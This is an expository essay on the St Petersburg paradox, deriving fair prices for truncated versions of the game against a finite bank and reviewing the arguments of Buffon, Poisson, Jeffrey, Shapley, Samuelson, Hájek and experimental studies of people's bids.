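# The truncated St Petersburg game and the finite-bankroll resolution

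## The St Petersburg game and the price of its truncated version

In the St Petersburg game, a player pays a fee to play once. Someone tosses a fair coin until it first lands heads, and the player collects $2 if this happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and in general 2^n dollars on toss n. Mathematicians and philosophers have argued for three centuries about how large a fee the game is worth.

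The standard measure of a gamble's value is its expected value, the sum of each possible prize multiplied by its probability. The older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* gives the example of a die that pays $12 on a six and nothing otherwise. Its expected value is one sixth of $12, or $2, and the average win approaches $2 over a long series of throws. A $2 entry fee therefore favours neither side in the long run. A game's fair price is the entry fee equal to its expected value.

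Now do the same for the coin. Heads can come first on toss n only after n − 1 tails, so the probability is 1/2 for the first toss, 1/4 for the second, 1/8 for the third, and 1/2^n for toss n. The probability halves at each step while the prize doubles, and every toss adds exactly one dollar:

(1/2 × $2) + (1/4 × $4) + (1/8 × $8) + … = $1 + $1 + $1 + …

The number of tosses has no limit, so the sum grows without bound. The expected value is therefore infinite, although every prize a player can win is finite. Judged by expected value, any finite fee is a bargain, even a million dollars.

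Hardly anyone believes this. Half of all games pay $2, and three quarters pay $4 or less. A player who had paid a million dollars would need nineteen tails in a row to get the money back, and the chance of that is 1 in 524,288. In *Strange Expectations*, the philosopher Ian Hacking (1980) thought few people would pay even $25. The game appears to be a counterexample to the principle that a rational person maximizes expected value, though it involves no contradiction in the strict logical sense, as the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out.

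The Swiss mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli posed the problem, with a die instead of a coin, in a letter of 9 September 1713, the first item in the *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game* (2013). Gabriel Cramer of Geneva restated it with a coin in 1728. Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli made it famous in a 1738 paper for the journal of the St Petersburg Academy, which gave the game its name. Daniel's answer, published in English as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1954), was that money becomes less useful the more of it a person has, so a thousand ducats mean more to a pauper than to a rich man. He therefore valued gambles by the utility of their prizes, meaning their worth to the person who receives them, rather than by the amount of money. By his calculation, a game whose prizes start at one ducat is worth exactly two ducats to someone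 who owns nothing and about six to someone who owns a thousand.

The finite-bankroll resolution assumes that the player values every dollar equally, however rich the game might make her. It relies on the fact that the person offering the game has promised unlimited prizes but has only a finite amount of money.

### The fair price against a finite bank

Let W be the bank, meaning the total that this person can pay. If heads comes early enough that 2^n is at most W, the player receives the full prize of 2^n dollars. If 2^n exceeds W, she receives W and the bank is empty. Her winnings are therefore the smaller of 2^n and W, written min(2^n, W).

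Let L be the number of the last toss whose prize the bank can pay in full. Then 2^L is no more than W and 2^(L+1) is more than W, so L is the whole-number part of log2 W. The calculation then has two parts.

If the first heads comes on any toss from 1 to L, the payout is the same as in the original game. Each of these L outcomes adds $1 to the expected value, for a total of L dollars.

If heads comes later than toss L, the player gets W, and it makes no difference how much later. This happens exactly when the first L tosses all land tails, which has probability 1/2^L. All the remaining possibilities together, infinitely many of them, therefore add W/2^L dollars. The sum of the two parts is

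fair price = L + W/2^L

which is equivalent to a result that Siméon-Denis Poisson published in 1837, in Poisson's *Researches into the Probabilities of Judgements*.

For example, a bank with $100 can pay prizes of $2, $4, $8, $16, $32 and $64 in full, so L is 6. If the first six tosses are all tails, which happens with probability 1/64, the player gets the whole $100. The price is therefore 6 + 100/64, or about $7.56.

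Because W lies between 2^L and twice 2^L, the second term is always at least $1 and less than $2. The price exceeds log2 W by between 91 cents and a dollar, so it grows very slowly with the bank. Doubling the bank raises L by one and leaves W/2^L unchanged, so the price rises by exactly $1, whether the bank goes from one million dollars to two million or from one trillion to two trillion.

| Bank (W) | Last toss paid in full (L) | Fair price | Chance that the prize outgrows the bank |
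|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 9 | $10.95 | 1 in 512 |
| $1 million | 19 | $20.91 | 1 in 524,288 |
| $16,777,216 (2^24) | 24 | $25.00 | 1 in 16.8 million |
| $1 billion | 29 | $30.86 | 1 in 537 million |
| $1 trillion | 39 | $40.82 | 1 in 550 billion |
| 10^80 dollars | 265 | $266.69 | 1 in 5.9 × 10^79 |

The last row is a deliberately extreme case, since 10^80 is a common estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Even if the banker had a dollar for every atom, the game would be worth less than $267.

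In the row for 2^24 dollars, a bank of about $16.8 million, a plausible sum for a casino to have at hand, gives a fair price of $25, the figure in Hacking's guess. The older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gets nearly the same result by assuming that money stops being useful beyond $17 million, which makes the maximum price a little above $25. A ceiling on utility has the same effect on the price as a ceiling on payment. These results don't show that people who refuse to pay $25 have estimated the casino's reserves, since Hacking's figure is an impression of what most people would refuse, and a bank half the size would give a price of $24.

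These prices are directly comparable with others in print only if the first prize is the same. Many authors follow Cramer and Daniel Bernoulli in starting at $1 instead of $2, which halves every prize. Without a limit on the bank, the price is infinite either way, but with a limit, starting at $1 roughly halves it. In *The St Petersburg paradox*, lecture notes for a course in computational cognitive science, Navarro and Perfors start at $1 and derive a price of $15.93 for a bank of $1 billion, against $30.86 in the table. Their price is 50 cents more than half of $30.86 because the same bank can cover one more toss when the prizes are half as large, and each toss in that version is worth 50 cents.

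### Three ways to cut the game short

The formula assumes that a player whose prize exceeds the bank takes everything the bank holds. Navarro and Perfors defend this as the natural assumption, arguing that nobody can sue for money the other party does not have. Other writers truncate the game differently, often without saying so, and their prices differ by a dollar or two.

Some writers assume that the player gets nothing if the prize is more than the bank holds. The second part of the calculation then disappears and the price is L, which is $19 for a bank of a million dollars and $29 for a billion. Popular tables that give a price of exactly $20 for a bank of $1,050,000 follow this rule. If the bank instead paid out all it had, the price would be $21. Poisson begins with a game of this kind, in which play ends in a draw if heads has not come within m tosses, and he values it at m francs.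 The philosophers Alan Hájek and Harris Nover also imagine such games, "called off" after ten tosses, eleven, twelve and so on, in a passage quoted in the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. The rule is a rather odd account of a banker in difficulties, because with a million dollars in the bank, heads on toss 19 would bring the player $524,288 but heads on toss 20 would bring her nothing.

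A third possibility is to fix the number of tosses in advance. Play stops after N tosses, and a player who has seen only tails receives 2^N dollars, the same prize as for heads on the final toss. Each toss contributes $1 to the expected value. The unbroken run of tails has probability 1/2^N and pays 2^N dollars, which adds another $1, so the price is N + 1 dollars. The mathematicians Lucy Martinez and Doron Zeilberger (2023) adopt this version in *A Guide to the Risk-Averse Gambler and Resolving the St. Petersburg Paradox*, and regard it as the only meaningful one because they reject infinite sums altogether. If the bank holds an exact power of two dollars, the game is worth the same whether it stops at the last toss the bank can cover or the bank pays out all it holds. Otherwise, the early stop makes the game worth slightly less. With a bank of a million dollars, a game that ends after 19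 tosses is worth $20, against $20.91 when the bank pays out everything.

These rules are easy to confuse. The older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a casino that ends play after N tosses and pays for an unfinished run. For N = 25, the entry gives an expected value of $25 and connects it with Hacking's figure, but the rule as described gives $26. To get $25, the casino would have to pay nothing for the unfinished run or stop one toss sooner. The one-dollar difference doesn't affect the dispute over the paradox, and under any of the three rules the price stays close to the logarithm of the largest prize.

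### How often a fair price pays off

Even a fair price of $20 or $30 is much more than a player usually wins. Suppose the bank holds $1 billion, which makes the fair price $30.86, and the player pays $30. Her expected gain is 86 cents. But the prizes run $2, $4, $8, $16, $32 and so on, so to come out ahead she must win at least $32, which requires the first four tosses to be tails. This happens in 1 game in 16, while in half of all games she loses $28.

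A fee of $25 would make her losses smaller and her wins larger, but it would not improve her odds, because there is no prize between $16 and $32. The older Stanford entry puts the chance of winning more than $25 at less than one in 25, which is too low.

Most of the $30.86 price comes from large prizes that are rarely won. Fifteen games in sixteen end in one of the four smallest prizes, which together contribute only $4. Games that open with ten tails in a row contribute $20.86, more than two thirds of the price, although fewer than one game in a thousand opens this way. Limiting the bank removes infinitely many one-dollar contributions from the sum, but the remaining ones are still spread evenly over prizes that differ enormously in how often they are won.

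A favourable average is a weak reason to play once for high stakes. The philosopher of science John Norton, in *Paradoxes For Probability*, compares a series of coin bets that all have an expected value of $1. They range from one in which the player wins $3 or loses $1 to one in which she wins $1,000,002 or loses $1,000,000. Norton observes that the average hardly affects the decision whether to take the most extreme bet.

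Repeated play helps the player, and how much depends on how rare the important prizes are. Martinez and Zeilberger analyse a very short game, with at most five tosses and a top prize of 32 ducats. Its fair price is 6 ducats, and they charge the player 5. In a single game, she has a 75 per cent chance of losing money. Her chance of finishing ahead is about 91 per cent over 100 games and 97 per cent over 200. Over 1,000 games, her chance of not finishing ahead is only a few in a million.

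The player who pays $30 against a billion-dollar bank has a much longer wait. The first 29 tosses contribute $29 to the price, which is less than her fee. The remaining $1.86 gives her the advantage, and it comes entirely from games that begin with 29 tails, when the bank must pay out everything it has. If she played once a minute, day and night, she would see such a game on average about once in a thousand years.

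## The argument that no banker can pay, from Buffon to Jeffrey

In 1764 the French mathematician Alexis Fontaine published a solution to the St Petersburg problem that took account of what the parties owned. The naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon credited him in a footnote to the *Essays on Moral Arithmetic* of 1777. Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca (2010) published what they believe to be the first complete English translation, in *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon’s ‘Essays on Moral Arithmetic’*. According to the footnote, Fontaine's solution included a declaration of Peter's goods, since Peter can hand over no more than he has. Buffon probably mixed up the names. In his account of the game Peter is the player and Paul pays the prizes, so on a literal reading Fontaine limited the entry fee and not the prizes. But Buffon attached the note to a sentence about prizes that nobody could pay,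 and a little later he named Peter again where the sense seems to require the man who pays. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists Fontaine, with Buffon, among the eighteenth-century authors who objected that the game is unrealistic.

### Buffon's thirty terms

Buffon learned of the problem in 1730, when Cramer put it to him in Geneva. In his version the first prize is one écu, so each toss adds half an écu to the expected value. In article XVII he asks how many of these half-écus a player can really hope for.

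The prize on toss 30 is 2^29 écus, or 536,870,912 (the English translation mistakenly has 520,870,912). Buffon thought this was perhaps all the money in the kingdom of France. The prize on toss 40 is 1,024 times as large, so it would take that many kingdoms as rich as France to pay it. He granted that a coin can fall the same way a hundred times running, but thought it impossible to pay the player afterwards. He struck out every term beyond the fortieth, which left forty half-écus, or 20 écus. Then he noticed that toss 31 already calls for more than a thousand million écus, more than the richest kingdom in Europe possessed. He removed terms 31 to 40 as well, and the price fell to 15 écus.

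In this calculation, the player gets nothing if the prize is too large to pay. If she received all the money in France instead, the price would be 15½ écus.

Buffon thought either figure was still too high, and that no one with common sense would give twenty écus for the game, or even ten. The limit on the bank was never his main explanation. In article XVI he names two other causes of the conflict between calculation and common sense: people rightly treat very small probabilities as zero, and money becomes less useful as it accumulates. He also doesn't mention the bank in the letter on the problem that he sent Cramer in October 1730, where he relies entirely on the usefulness of money.

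Buffon first tried to get below 15 écus with an experiment, which Hey and colleagues think may be the earliest statistical experiment on record. A child tossed a coin through 2,048 complete games, and Buffon wrote down the prizes.

| Prize in écus | Games in Buffon's trial | Games predicted by theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,060 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 494 | 512 |
| 4 | 232 | 256 |
| 8 | 137 | 128 |
| 16 | 56 | 64 |
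| 32 | 29 | 32 |
| 64 | 25 | 16 |
| 128 | 8 | 8 |
| 256 | 6 | 4 |
| 512 or more | 0 | 4 |

Buffon gives the total winnings as 10,057 écus, an average of 4.91 per game, which he rounds to five. The results listed in the translation add up to only 2,047 games and 10,056 écus, so a one-écu game seems to be missing.

The average is a poor guide to the value of the game because it depends heavily on rare prizes. The expected number of prizes of 512 écus or more in 2,048 games is four, but the child won none, which happens only about one time in fifty. Buffon himself saw a deeper difficulty, which is that a longer trial gives a higher price. By his reckoning, the average should be about 4 écus for 256 games, 5 for 1,024 and 10 for 1,048,576. He answered that nobody could play a million games, since at two minutes a game and six hours a day they would take more than thirteen years (nearly sixteen,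 in fact). His argument relies on the length of a player's life and doesn't involve the banker's wealth.

Having settled on five écus, Buffon used the figure to work out how quickly money loses its usefulness. He looked for a scale on which the prizes would grow by a constant factor and the game would be worth exactly five. The factor is 9/5, since

1/2 × (1 + 9/10 + 81/100 + …) = 5

On this scale, a man with 20,000 livres is only 1.8 times as well off as a man with 10,000. But the scale isn't independent evidence for a price of five écus, because Buffon chose it to produce that price.

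Buffon's remaining argument is about small probabilities. By his mortality tables, a man of 56 has about one chance in 10,000 of dying on any given day, yet he doesn't fear it. Buffon concluded that a probability this small counts as zero. In article XX he argued that the fear of death is much stronger than other hopes and fears, so in other matters a chance below 1 in 1,000 should count as almost nothing. The probability that heads first comes up on toss 10 is 1/1,024, so he stopped there. The ten terms are worth half an écu each, which again gives five écus. His original threshold of 1 in 10,000 would have kept thirteen terms and given 6½ écus.

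The agreement on five is less impressive than Buffon made it sound. If money loses usefulness at his rate and the player also ignores everything after toss 10, the game is worth about 3.3 écus, so Buffon needed only one of his two arguments to reach five.

Later experiments give some support to the idea that people neglect small probabilities. Neugebauer (2010), in *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox*, asked people how much they would pay for versions of the game with different maximum lengths. Their offers were the same for every version that allowed more than six tails in a row. Doubts about whether the bank could pay can hardly explain this, since an experimenter can easily pay the prizes at which the offers stop rising.

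### Whose fortune sets the price

Sixty years after Buffon's essay, Poisson based his whole argument on the banker's wealth. In *Researches into the Probabilities of Judgements in Criminal and Civil Cases*, he used the standard prizes, in francs instead of dollars, and supposed that the banker had 100 million. The largest power of two within this fortune is 2^26, about 67 million, so the banker can pay in full if the game ends on any of the first 26 tosses, which together contribute 26 francs to the price. If the first 26 tosses are all tails, which has a probability of 1 in 67 million, the player collects the whole 100 million, and this adds another 1.49 francs. The price is therefore 27.49 francs, and a player who pays 28 or more should expect to lose on average.

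Poisson thought this removed the difficulty. He attributed the infinite price to the conditions of the game, which ignored the banker's ability to pay, and not to any fault in expected value. He observed that no one would risk a thousand francs on the game, and that its expected value falls below that amount once the calculation includes the banker's fortune.

Buffon had set a stricter test than Poisson, since he thought even ten times the smallest prize was too high a price. His 15 écus and Poisson's 27.49 francs are both roughly fourteen or fifteen times the smallest prize, so the two men disagreed about whether nearly the same price was low enough. Calculating how the bank's limited funds reduce the price could not settle that disagreement.

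Daniel Bernoulli had obtained a finite price by valuing the prizes according to the player's own wealth, and Pierre-Simon Laplace applied the same rule under the name of moral expectation. Poisson objected that the player's fee should depend on whether the banker can pay her in full. Under Poisson's rule, a pauper and a rich man should offer the same banker the same fee, rather than different fees as under Bernoulli's, and both should offer less to a poorer banker.

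A player can follow both rules, limiting the prizes to what the bank holds and then converting them into utility, but the limit then makes almost no difference. Under Bernoulli's rule, Poisson's unlimited game is worth 4 francs to a player who owns nothing. A bank of 100 million francs lowers this by far less than a centime, because the largest prizes already add almost nothing to the expected utility. Poisson's argument therefore matters mainly to someone who rejects Bernoulli's and values every franc equally.

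### Jeffrey and the printing press

The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey put the argument bluntly in *The Logic of Decision* (1965; second edition 1983). He wrote that anyone who offers the game "is a liar, for he is pretending to have an indefinitely large bank" (quoted in Hájek, *In Memory of Richard Jeffrey*, 2004). All the money in existence would not cover the possible prizes.

Poisson had told the player to pay less because her banker might run out of money. According to the older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Jeffrey argued that the banker is really offering a similar game with an upper limit on the winnings, not the St Petersburg game itself. That game has a finite price, so a person who maximizes expected value never has to make the absurd choice that the paradox seems to require.

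A government, however, could print the money to pay, though this would not create more goods to buy. Jeffrey imagined the Treasury honouring the contract with "a crisp new billion billion dollar bill", and answered that the resulting inflation would make such prizes much less desirable than their face value suggests.

Suppose that M dollars are in circulation and that prices rise in proportion to the quantity of money. If the Treasury prints a prize of P dollars, the winner can buy what P × M/(M + P) dollars would have bought before. This is almost exactly P for a small prize, and it approaches M but never exceeds it for an enormous one. If M is 2^40 dollars, about $1.1 trillion, the expected purchasing power of a game with unlimited printed prizes is about $39.50. If an ordinary bank held 2^40 dollars and paid out everything it had when it could not cover a prize, the expected payout would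 be $41. The player is slightly worse off with printed prizes because printing even the prizes that an ordinary bank could cover pushes prices up a little.

Jeffrey concluded that the offer is either illusory or has a finite expected desirability, his word for utility. He thought the same holds for prizes that money cannot buy, and considered a game in which the player wins 2^n years of life in good health. Inflation cannot reduce the value of these prizes, so he has to say either that nobody can deliver them or that additional years of healthy life eventually become less desirable.

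The remark about liars also fits awkwardly with the rest of Jeffrey's theory, in which a rational choice depends on the agent's beliefs and preferences, whether or not the beliefs are true. If a player thinks the bank might be able to pay, it doesn't matter whether it actually can. Hájek, who attended Jeffrey's seminars at Princeton, therefore restates the argument as a joint restriction on probability and desirability. A rational agent can give the game a probability above zero only if the desirability of the prizes grows slowly enough to keep the expected value finite, so if it keeps doubling, she must give the game a probability of zero.

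Hájek shows that this restriction follows from Jeffrey's axioms for rational preference, which never allow a prospect with positive probability to have infinite desirability. He concedes that some of these axioms are less compelling as requirements of rationality than the rules of probability are. His argument solves the paradox for readers who already accept the axioms, but gives those who doubt expected value little reason to accept them.

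### Disbelieving players and unwilling sellers

In *The Petersburg Paradox: A Con Game?*, the game theorist Lloyd Shapley (1972) argued that even a person who is indifferent to risk and values every dollar equally would refuse to pay a large fee, because no rational person would believe in the payoff. The absurd conclusion depends on an easily overlooked extra assumption, that the gambler is credulous enough to trust the offer.

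Shapley and Jeffrey both suspected a swindle. Shapley wanted to use this suspicion to show that the game is no objection to valuing money at a constant rate. But once Jeffrey had brought in the Treasury, he relied on the declining desirability of money, which Shapley hoped to do without.

Shapley's conclusion holds only if the player's confidence that the bank will pay falls fast enough as the prizes grow. Hájek describes one form her doubt could take. She might give the correct probability, 1/2^100, to heads coming first on toss 100, but a far smaller probability to this happening and the bank then paying 2^100 dollars. Suppose, for simplicity, that she expects either full payment or nothing. Each toss then contributes one dollar multiplied by her confidence that the bank would pay that prize. If her confidence is 90 per cent for the first toss and falls by a tenth with each further toss,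 the contributions are 90 cents, 81 cents, 73 cents and so on, and the game is worth $9. But if her confidence falls only in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the sum is still infinite, although she becomes almost certain that the bank would default on the largest prizes. The simplest case in which it falls fast enough is a fixed limit on what she believes the bank can pay, which leads back to Poisson's calculation.

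The banker also has reason to refuse the game. In *Élémens du calcul des probabilités*, published posthumously in 1805, Condorcet limited it to 36 tosses, with a first prize of one denier and no prize if the winning side has not come up by then. The fair price is 18 deniers, a small sum at 240 deniers to the livre. But the banker needs 2^35 deniers, about 143 million livres, to cover the last prize (the English translation gives a tenth of this figure). Condorcet thought that no sane person with such a fortune would expose it to even a tiny risk for 18 deniers.

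He did not think that limiting the tosses solved the problem by itself. He considered the expected value an acceptable price only when the players can repeat the game often enough to have nearly equal chances of winning and losing, which for this game means allowing very few tosses.

The economist Paul Samuelson argued that no seller would offer the game. In the unlimited game, any finite fee leaves the seller with an infinite expected loss, so he would have to ask for more than any buyer could pay. Unlike Jeffrey's argument, this one applies equally to an honest banker with unlimited funds. It explains why nobody sells St Petersburg games, but a player who received an offer would still have to decide what it was worth.

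Among recent authors, Martinez and Zeilberger reject the infinite game most firmly. They call the original paradox "utter nonsense", partly because life is finite, and accept only the version that stops after a fixed number of rounds. Even in that version, they say a risk-averse gambler offered slightly less than the fair price should insist on playing many times rather than once, and should refuse if the number of games she needs is impractical.

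They object to infinite sums, so their argument does not depend on any banker's wealth, but for the same reason it does not tell us how many rounds to allow. A game of up to a million rounds is finite, and so meaningful by their standard, yet its fair price is 1,000,001 ducats. To bring the price down to something a person might pay, they would need a reason to stop much sooner, such as the limit Poisson found in the banker's fortune.

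## Whether a limited bank resolves the paradox

People may offer little for the St Petersburg game because they suspect that the bank cannot pay, a psychological claim that experiments can test. Poisson and Jeffrey defended a different claim, that expected value gives sensible advice once the calculation accounts for the bank's limited funds. Whether they were right does not depend on whether players actually think about the bank.

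### What people bid when the bank can pay

If distrust of the bank explains the low offers, that distrust should disappear when the top prize is small enough for an experimenter to carry in a bag. People should then bid roughly the fair price and raise their bids as the top prize rises.

Neugebauer reports that in February 2007 James Cox and colleagues offered thirty people nine truncated games, with limits of one to nine tosses, each for 25 cents less than its expected value. The players staked their own money, and the experimenters picked one game at random to play for real. A person who trusts the bank and values every dollar equally should accept all nine games, but most of the players did not.

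Neugebauer varied the top prize across groups. His prizes started at €1, so each doubling of the top prize added 50 cents to the fair price. In a student restaurant in Hannover, he and two students asked 361 people the most they would pay to play, then offered them the game for €5. At the University of Granada, students wrote down bids in an auction. The highest bidder played and paid the second-highest bid, a rule that gives bidders no reason to misstate what the game is worth to them. The groups had 50 to 85 members in Hannover and 28 to 62 in Granada.

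| Top prize | Fair price | Hannover median | Hannover mean | Granada median | Granada mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €10 | €2.63 | €1.00 | €1.39 | | |
| €16 | €3.00 | €2.00 | €2.58 | €1.10 | €1.44 |
| €32 | €3.50 | €3.00 | €3.56 | €1.58 | €2.06 |
| €50 | €3.78 | €3.00 | €3.17 | | |
| €64 | €4.00 | | | €1.50 | €2.09 |
| €100 | €4.28 | €3.00 | €4.82 | | |
| €128 | €4.50 | | | €1.94 | €2.16 |
| €1,000 | €5.98 | €3.00 | €5.91 | | |
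| €1,024 | €6.00 | | | €2.00 | €2.12 |

Bids rise with the top prize at first, faster than the formula predicts, and then level off. In Granada, doubling the top prize from €16 to €32 raised the fair price by a sixth and the average bid by more than 40 per cent. The next five doublings, from €32 to €1,024, added €2.50 to the fair price but only 6 cents to the average bid.

The Hannover averages, by contrast, are very close to the fair price, but the offers were hypothetical and a few very high ones pull the averages up. One person in the €100 group offered €100, and without that offer the group's average drops to about €3.69. When the game was actually for sale at €5, only 19 of the 99 people who had said they would pay at least that much bought it, and everyone who had named €50 or €100 declined.

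Samples of this size could show a flat line even if there were a modest rise. By Neugebauer's own calculation, each comparison between two of the Hannover groups with top prizes above €16 had less than a 50 per cent chance of detecting a small difference. He gets 83 per cent by combining three comparisons, but these are not independent because all three involve the €100 group.

He also compared a limited bank with an unlimited one directly. In a lecture in Hannover, 22 students bid for a game with a top prize of €250 and 28 bid for a game with no stated limit, while he showed them a bag containing a considerable amount of money. The fair price was €4.98 for the first group and would have been €7.61 for the second if they had thought he could pay €10,000. The average bids were €2.56 with the limit and €1.82 without it. This difference could easily be chance, but it is no evidence that the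 limit held bids down.

Other results fit badly with the idea that players are thinking about the bank. Under Poisson's rule the fee depends on the banker's fortune, not the player's, yet offers in the Hannover survey rose with the player's income, by about 75 cents for each step on an eight-step scale. The biologists Benjamin Hayden and Michael Platt found that people value each game more highly when they can play a longer series. Players who doubted the bank's ability to pay would value each game less, because a longer series makes a heavier demand on the bank. In 1989 William Bottom and colleagues collected hypothetical bids from students and from professionals in statistics, economics and management. One of the hypotheses they tested was a bank of 2^20 ducats, about a million, but the typical bid was close to the median payoff, far below what such a bank would justify.

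### Whether the truncated game is beside the point

The psychological claim does badly, but expected value might still be defended on the grounds that the truncated game is the only one anybody can face. Robert Martin rejects this defence in the older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry because the finite games "are not St. Petersburg". The physicist Yukalov (2021) agrees in *A Resolution of St. Petersburg Paradox*, arguing that, mathematically, a limit on prizes just changes the payoffs, utilities or probabilities after some toss, and that a limit on tosses is a special case of this. Neither limit determines what the original game is worth.

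A defender of the finite-bankroll resolution can answer that a game nobody can offer needs no price. Martin considers a comparison with Russell's barber, who shaves all and only the men who do not shave themselves. That puzzle ends when we see that no such barber can exist. But the barber's description contradicts itself, and the description of the St Petersburg game does not. The disagreement is about the scope of a theory of rational choice. The bank's limit matters if the theory only has to guide people through situations they could meet, but not if it has to give acceptable advice in every consistent case.

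Even on the narrower view, it would be a mistake to ban every gamble whose largest prizes nobody can cover, because unlimited prizes are harmless when their probabilities shrink much faster than the prizes grow. Nicolaus Bernoulli's letter of 1713 also contained a problem in which the prize grows by one coin with each throw instead of doubling. If the game is played by tossing a coin for dollar prizes, it is worth $2. Its prizes are unlimited, but limiting the bank to $20 lowers the price by less than a thousandth of a cent. Martin gives a more practical example, a life insurance policy that pays $100 for every birthday reached, without limit. An insurer can price it by extending the mortality tables, since the chance of surviving to very old ages falls fast enough.

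Martin also objects to Jeffrey's word "liar". Someone might offer the game without noticing that he could owe more than he has, or might notice and take the risk. When a gambler cannot pay a lost bet, we say that he defaulted, not that he never made a bet. This seems right, but it does not change Poisson's price, because a creditor values a debt by what she expects to collect, however sincerely the debtor promised.

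### Finding larger prizes

Martin Peterson tries to make the offer realistic in the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. He argues that the bank doesn't need to hold any money beforehand, because the player always wins a finite amount. The bank can toss the coin, see what it owes and then raise the sum, as long as its promise to pay is credible.

A promise to raise whatever finite sum falls due is still unlimited. Each possible payout is finite, but no finite fund is large enough for every possible outcome. Poisson's calculation still holds if W is the most the bank could ever raise. This may be far more than the bank holds today, but each doubling of W adds only a dollar to the price.

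Peterson next suggests a blank cheque from the central bank, on which the player fills in her winnings. He answers Jeffrey's objection about inflation by saying that the designer of the game can allow for it. But the designer can't do so when the prize is printed money, because its purchasing power has a ceiling, however many zeros the player writes. Neugebauer's alternative, a company that pays in newly issued shares, fails in the same way, because each further doubling dilutes the other shareholders but the winner can never own more than the whole company.

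Time is a less serious obstacle than money. The economist D. L. Brito argued that the tossing might last longer than the player lives, and Peterson answers by replacing the coin with a dart thrown at a line. The dart lands in the first half with probability 1/2, in the next quarter with probability 1/4, and so on, so a single throw settles the game. The dart is hardly necessary if the player tosses quickly, because at one toss a second the prize passes 10^80 dollars in under five minutes.

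The prizes need not be money. The game theorist Robert Aumann, whom Peterson quotes, suggested in 1977 that a ticket might lead to "some kind of open-ended activity", such as entering a monastery, climbing a mountain or doing research that might have spectacular results. Peterson adds days in Heaven and the Experience Machine, Robert Nozick's imaginary device that produces any experience its user wants. The machine would supply an experience worth 2^n units of utility for heads on toss n.

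Limiting the banker's fortune does not rule out prizes like these. Aumann's examples are less helpful for finding prizes that keep doubling in value. Climbing a mountain may be worth more than any sum of money, but the game then needs a prize worth twice as much, another worth twice as much as that, and so on for a hundred or more doublings. The Experience Machine can supply such prizes only because Peterson stipulates that it can. A defender of the finite-bankroll resolution who doubts this has to argue that utility has a ceiling, which is a claim about the player rather than the bank.

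Joseph Bertrand instead made the stakes smaller. According to Neugebauer, he proposed in 1889 that the banker could stake grains of sand or atoms of hydrogen, which are less scarce than coins. Paul Samuelson replied in 1960 that no stake is small enough if the number of tosses has no limit.

By the price formula, Bertrand's change achieves little. Suppose a bank has $1 million and the game's prizes start at 2 cents instead of $2. The unit is then one cent instead of one dollar, so the bank holds 100 million units instead of one million. The fair price rises from 20.91 units to 27.49, but in money it falls from almost $21 to about 27 cents. Even if the bank held 10^80 hydrogen atoms and paid prizes in atoms, the fair price would be about 267 atoms, which would not seem absurd to pay.

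### Using the truncated games against the resolution

Hájek and Nover use Poisson's calculation to argue that the full game has no finite value. Anyone who accepts the prices of the truncated games already accepts their premises. The game that ends without a prize after ten tails is worth $10. The full game pays at least as much however the coin lands, and sometimes more, so it must be worth at least $10. The same comparison with longer truncated games shows that it is worth at least $11, $12, $1,000 and any other finite sum.

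It is well known that reasoning from finite cases to an infinite one can be misleading. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* (Bartha, Barker and Hájek 2014) discusses a puzzle in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many slices and offers them to Eve. Each slice makes her better off, whatever else she takes, but if she takes infinitely many she is expelled from Eden. A series of sensible choices can therefore converge on a terrible one. Hájek and Nover's argument avoids this problem because it compares the full game directly with each truncated one, toss by toss, without assuming that the full game resembles the end of the series of truncated games.

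A critic who would not pay $1,000 for the game that stops after a thousand tosses can reject the argument at that point, but a defender of the finite-bankroll resolution cannot, because the resolution uses expected value to price truncated games. He can say only that nobody is able to offer the thousand-toss game either. Yukalov shows the difficulty by asking how many tosses a player should buy. Each extra toss adds a dollar of expected value, so if any finite number is for sale at 99 cents a toss, a player who maximizes expected value should always buy more, even though every game on offer is finite. Only the bank's limited funds set a maximum number of tosses.

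A limited bank does at least remove a conflict that Peterson finds in the unlimited game. The player knows that she will win a finite amount, yet the game's expected value is greater than any finite amount. If she went by expected value, she would be willing to pay more than she could possibly get back. With any bank of more than $2, the fair price is lower than the top prize, so this cannot happen.

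### When the player is unsure of the bank

So far the player has known that the bank has a limit. Hájek and Smithson (2012), in *Rationality and indeterminate probabilities*, point out that if she gives even a tiny probability to the bank's being able to pay any prize in full, the expected value is infinite again, because any probability above zero multiplied by infinity is infinite.

Suppose a player is almost certain that the bank holds $1 billion, but allows a one-in-a-billion chance that it has no limit. With a $1 billion bank, the game's expected value is $30.86. The chance of an unlimited bank adds a billionth of a dollar for each possible toss, so it takes a billion tosses to add one dollar. But the number of possible tosses is unlimited, so the total expected value is infinite. The same is true for any nonzero probability that the bank is unlimited, however small or unreasonable.

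The infinity also spreads to other choices, which is why Peterson calls the paradox contagious. A game from a bank the player half believes in has the same infinite expected value as a game from a stranger she thinks has a one-in-a-billion chance of paying, or a raffle ticket whose only prize is a chance to play. She therefore cannot use expected value to choose among them.

She could escape by giving the unlimited bank a probability of exactly zero, as Hájek's reading of Jeffrey requires if the desirability of the prizes keeps doubling. But under the usual rule for learning from evidence, a hypothesis with zero probability stays at zero whatever she observes, and it seems dogmatic to be that certain about a matter of fact. Hájek and Smithson propose a compromise for the Pasadena game, a relative of the St Petersburg game that mixes gains and losses so that it has no expected value. They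 let the player's probability be a range from zero to some positive number. Including zero lets her act, and the positive values keep her mind open.

For the unlimited bank, such a range gives an ordinary finite price at the bottom and an infinite one at the top. She still needs a reason to act on the bottom of the range, and the size of the bank doesn't give her one.

Perhaps the player can at least be certain that the bank is finite, even if she has no idea how large it is. Émile Borel thought this was enough. *Borel and the St. Petersburg Martingale* (Bru, Bru and Chung, 2009) discusses a late essay in which he granted that we have no precise information about the players' total fortune, but insisted that it must have a definite and therefore finite value.

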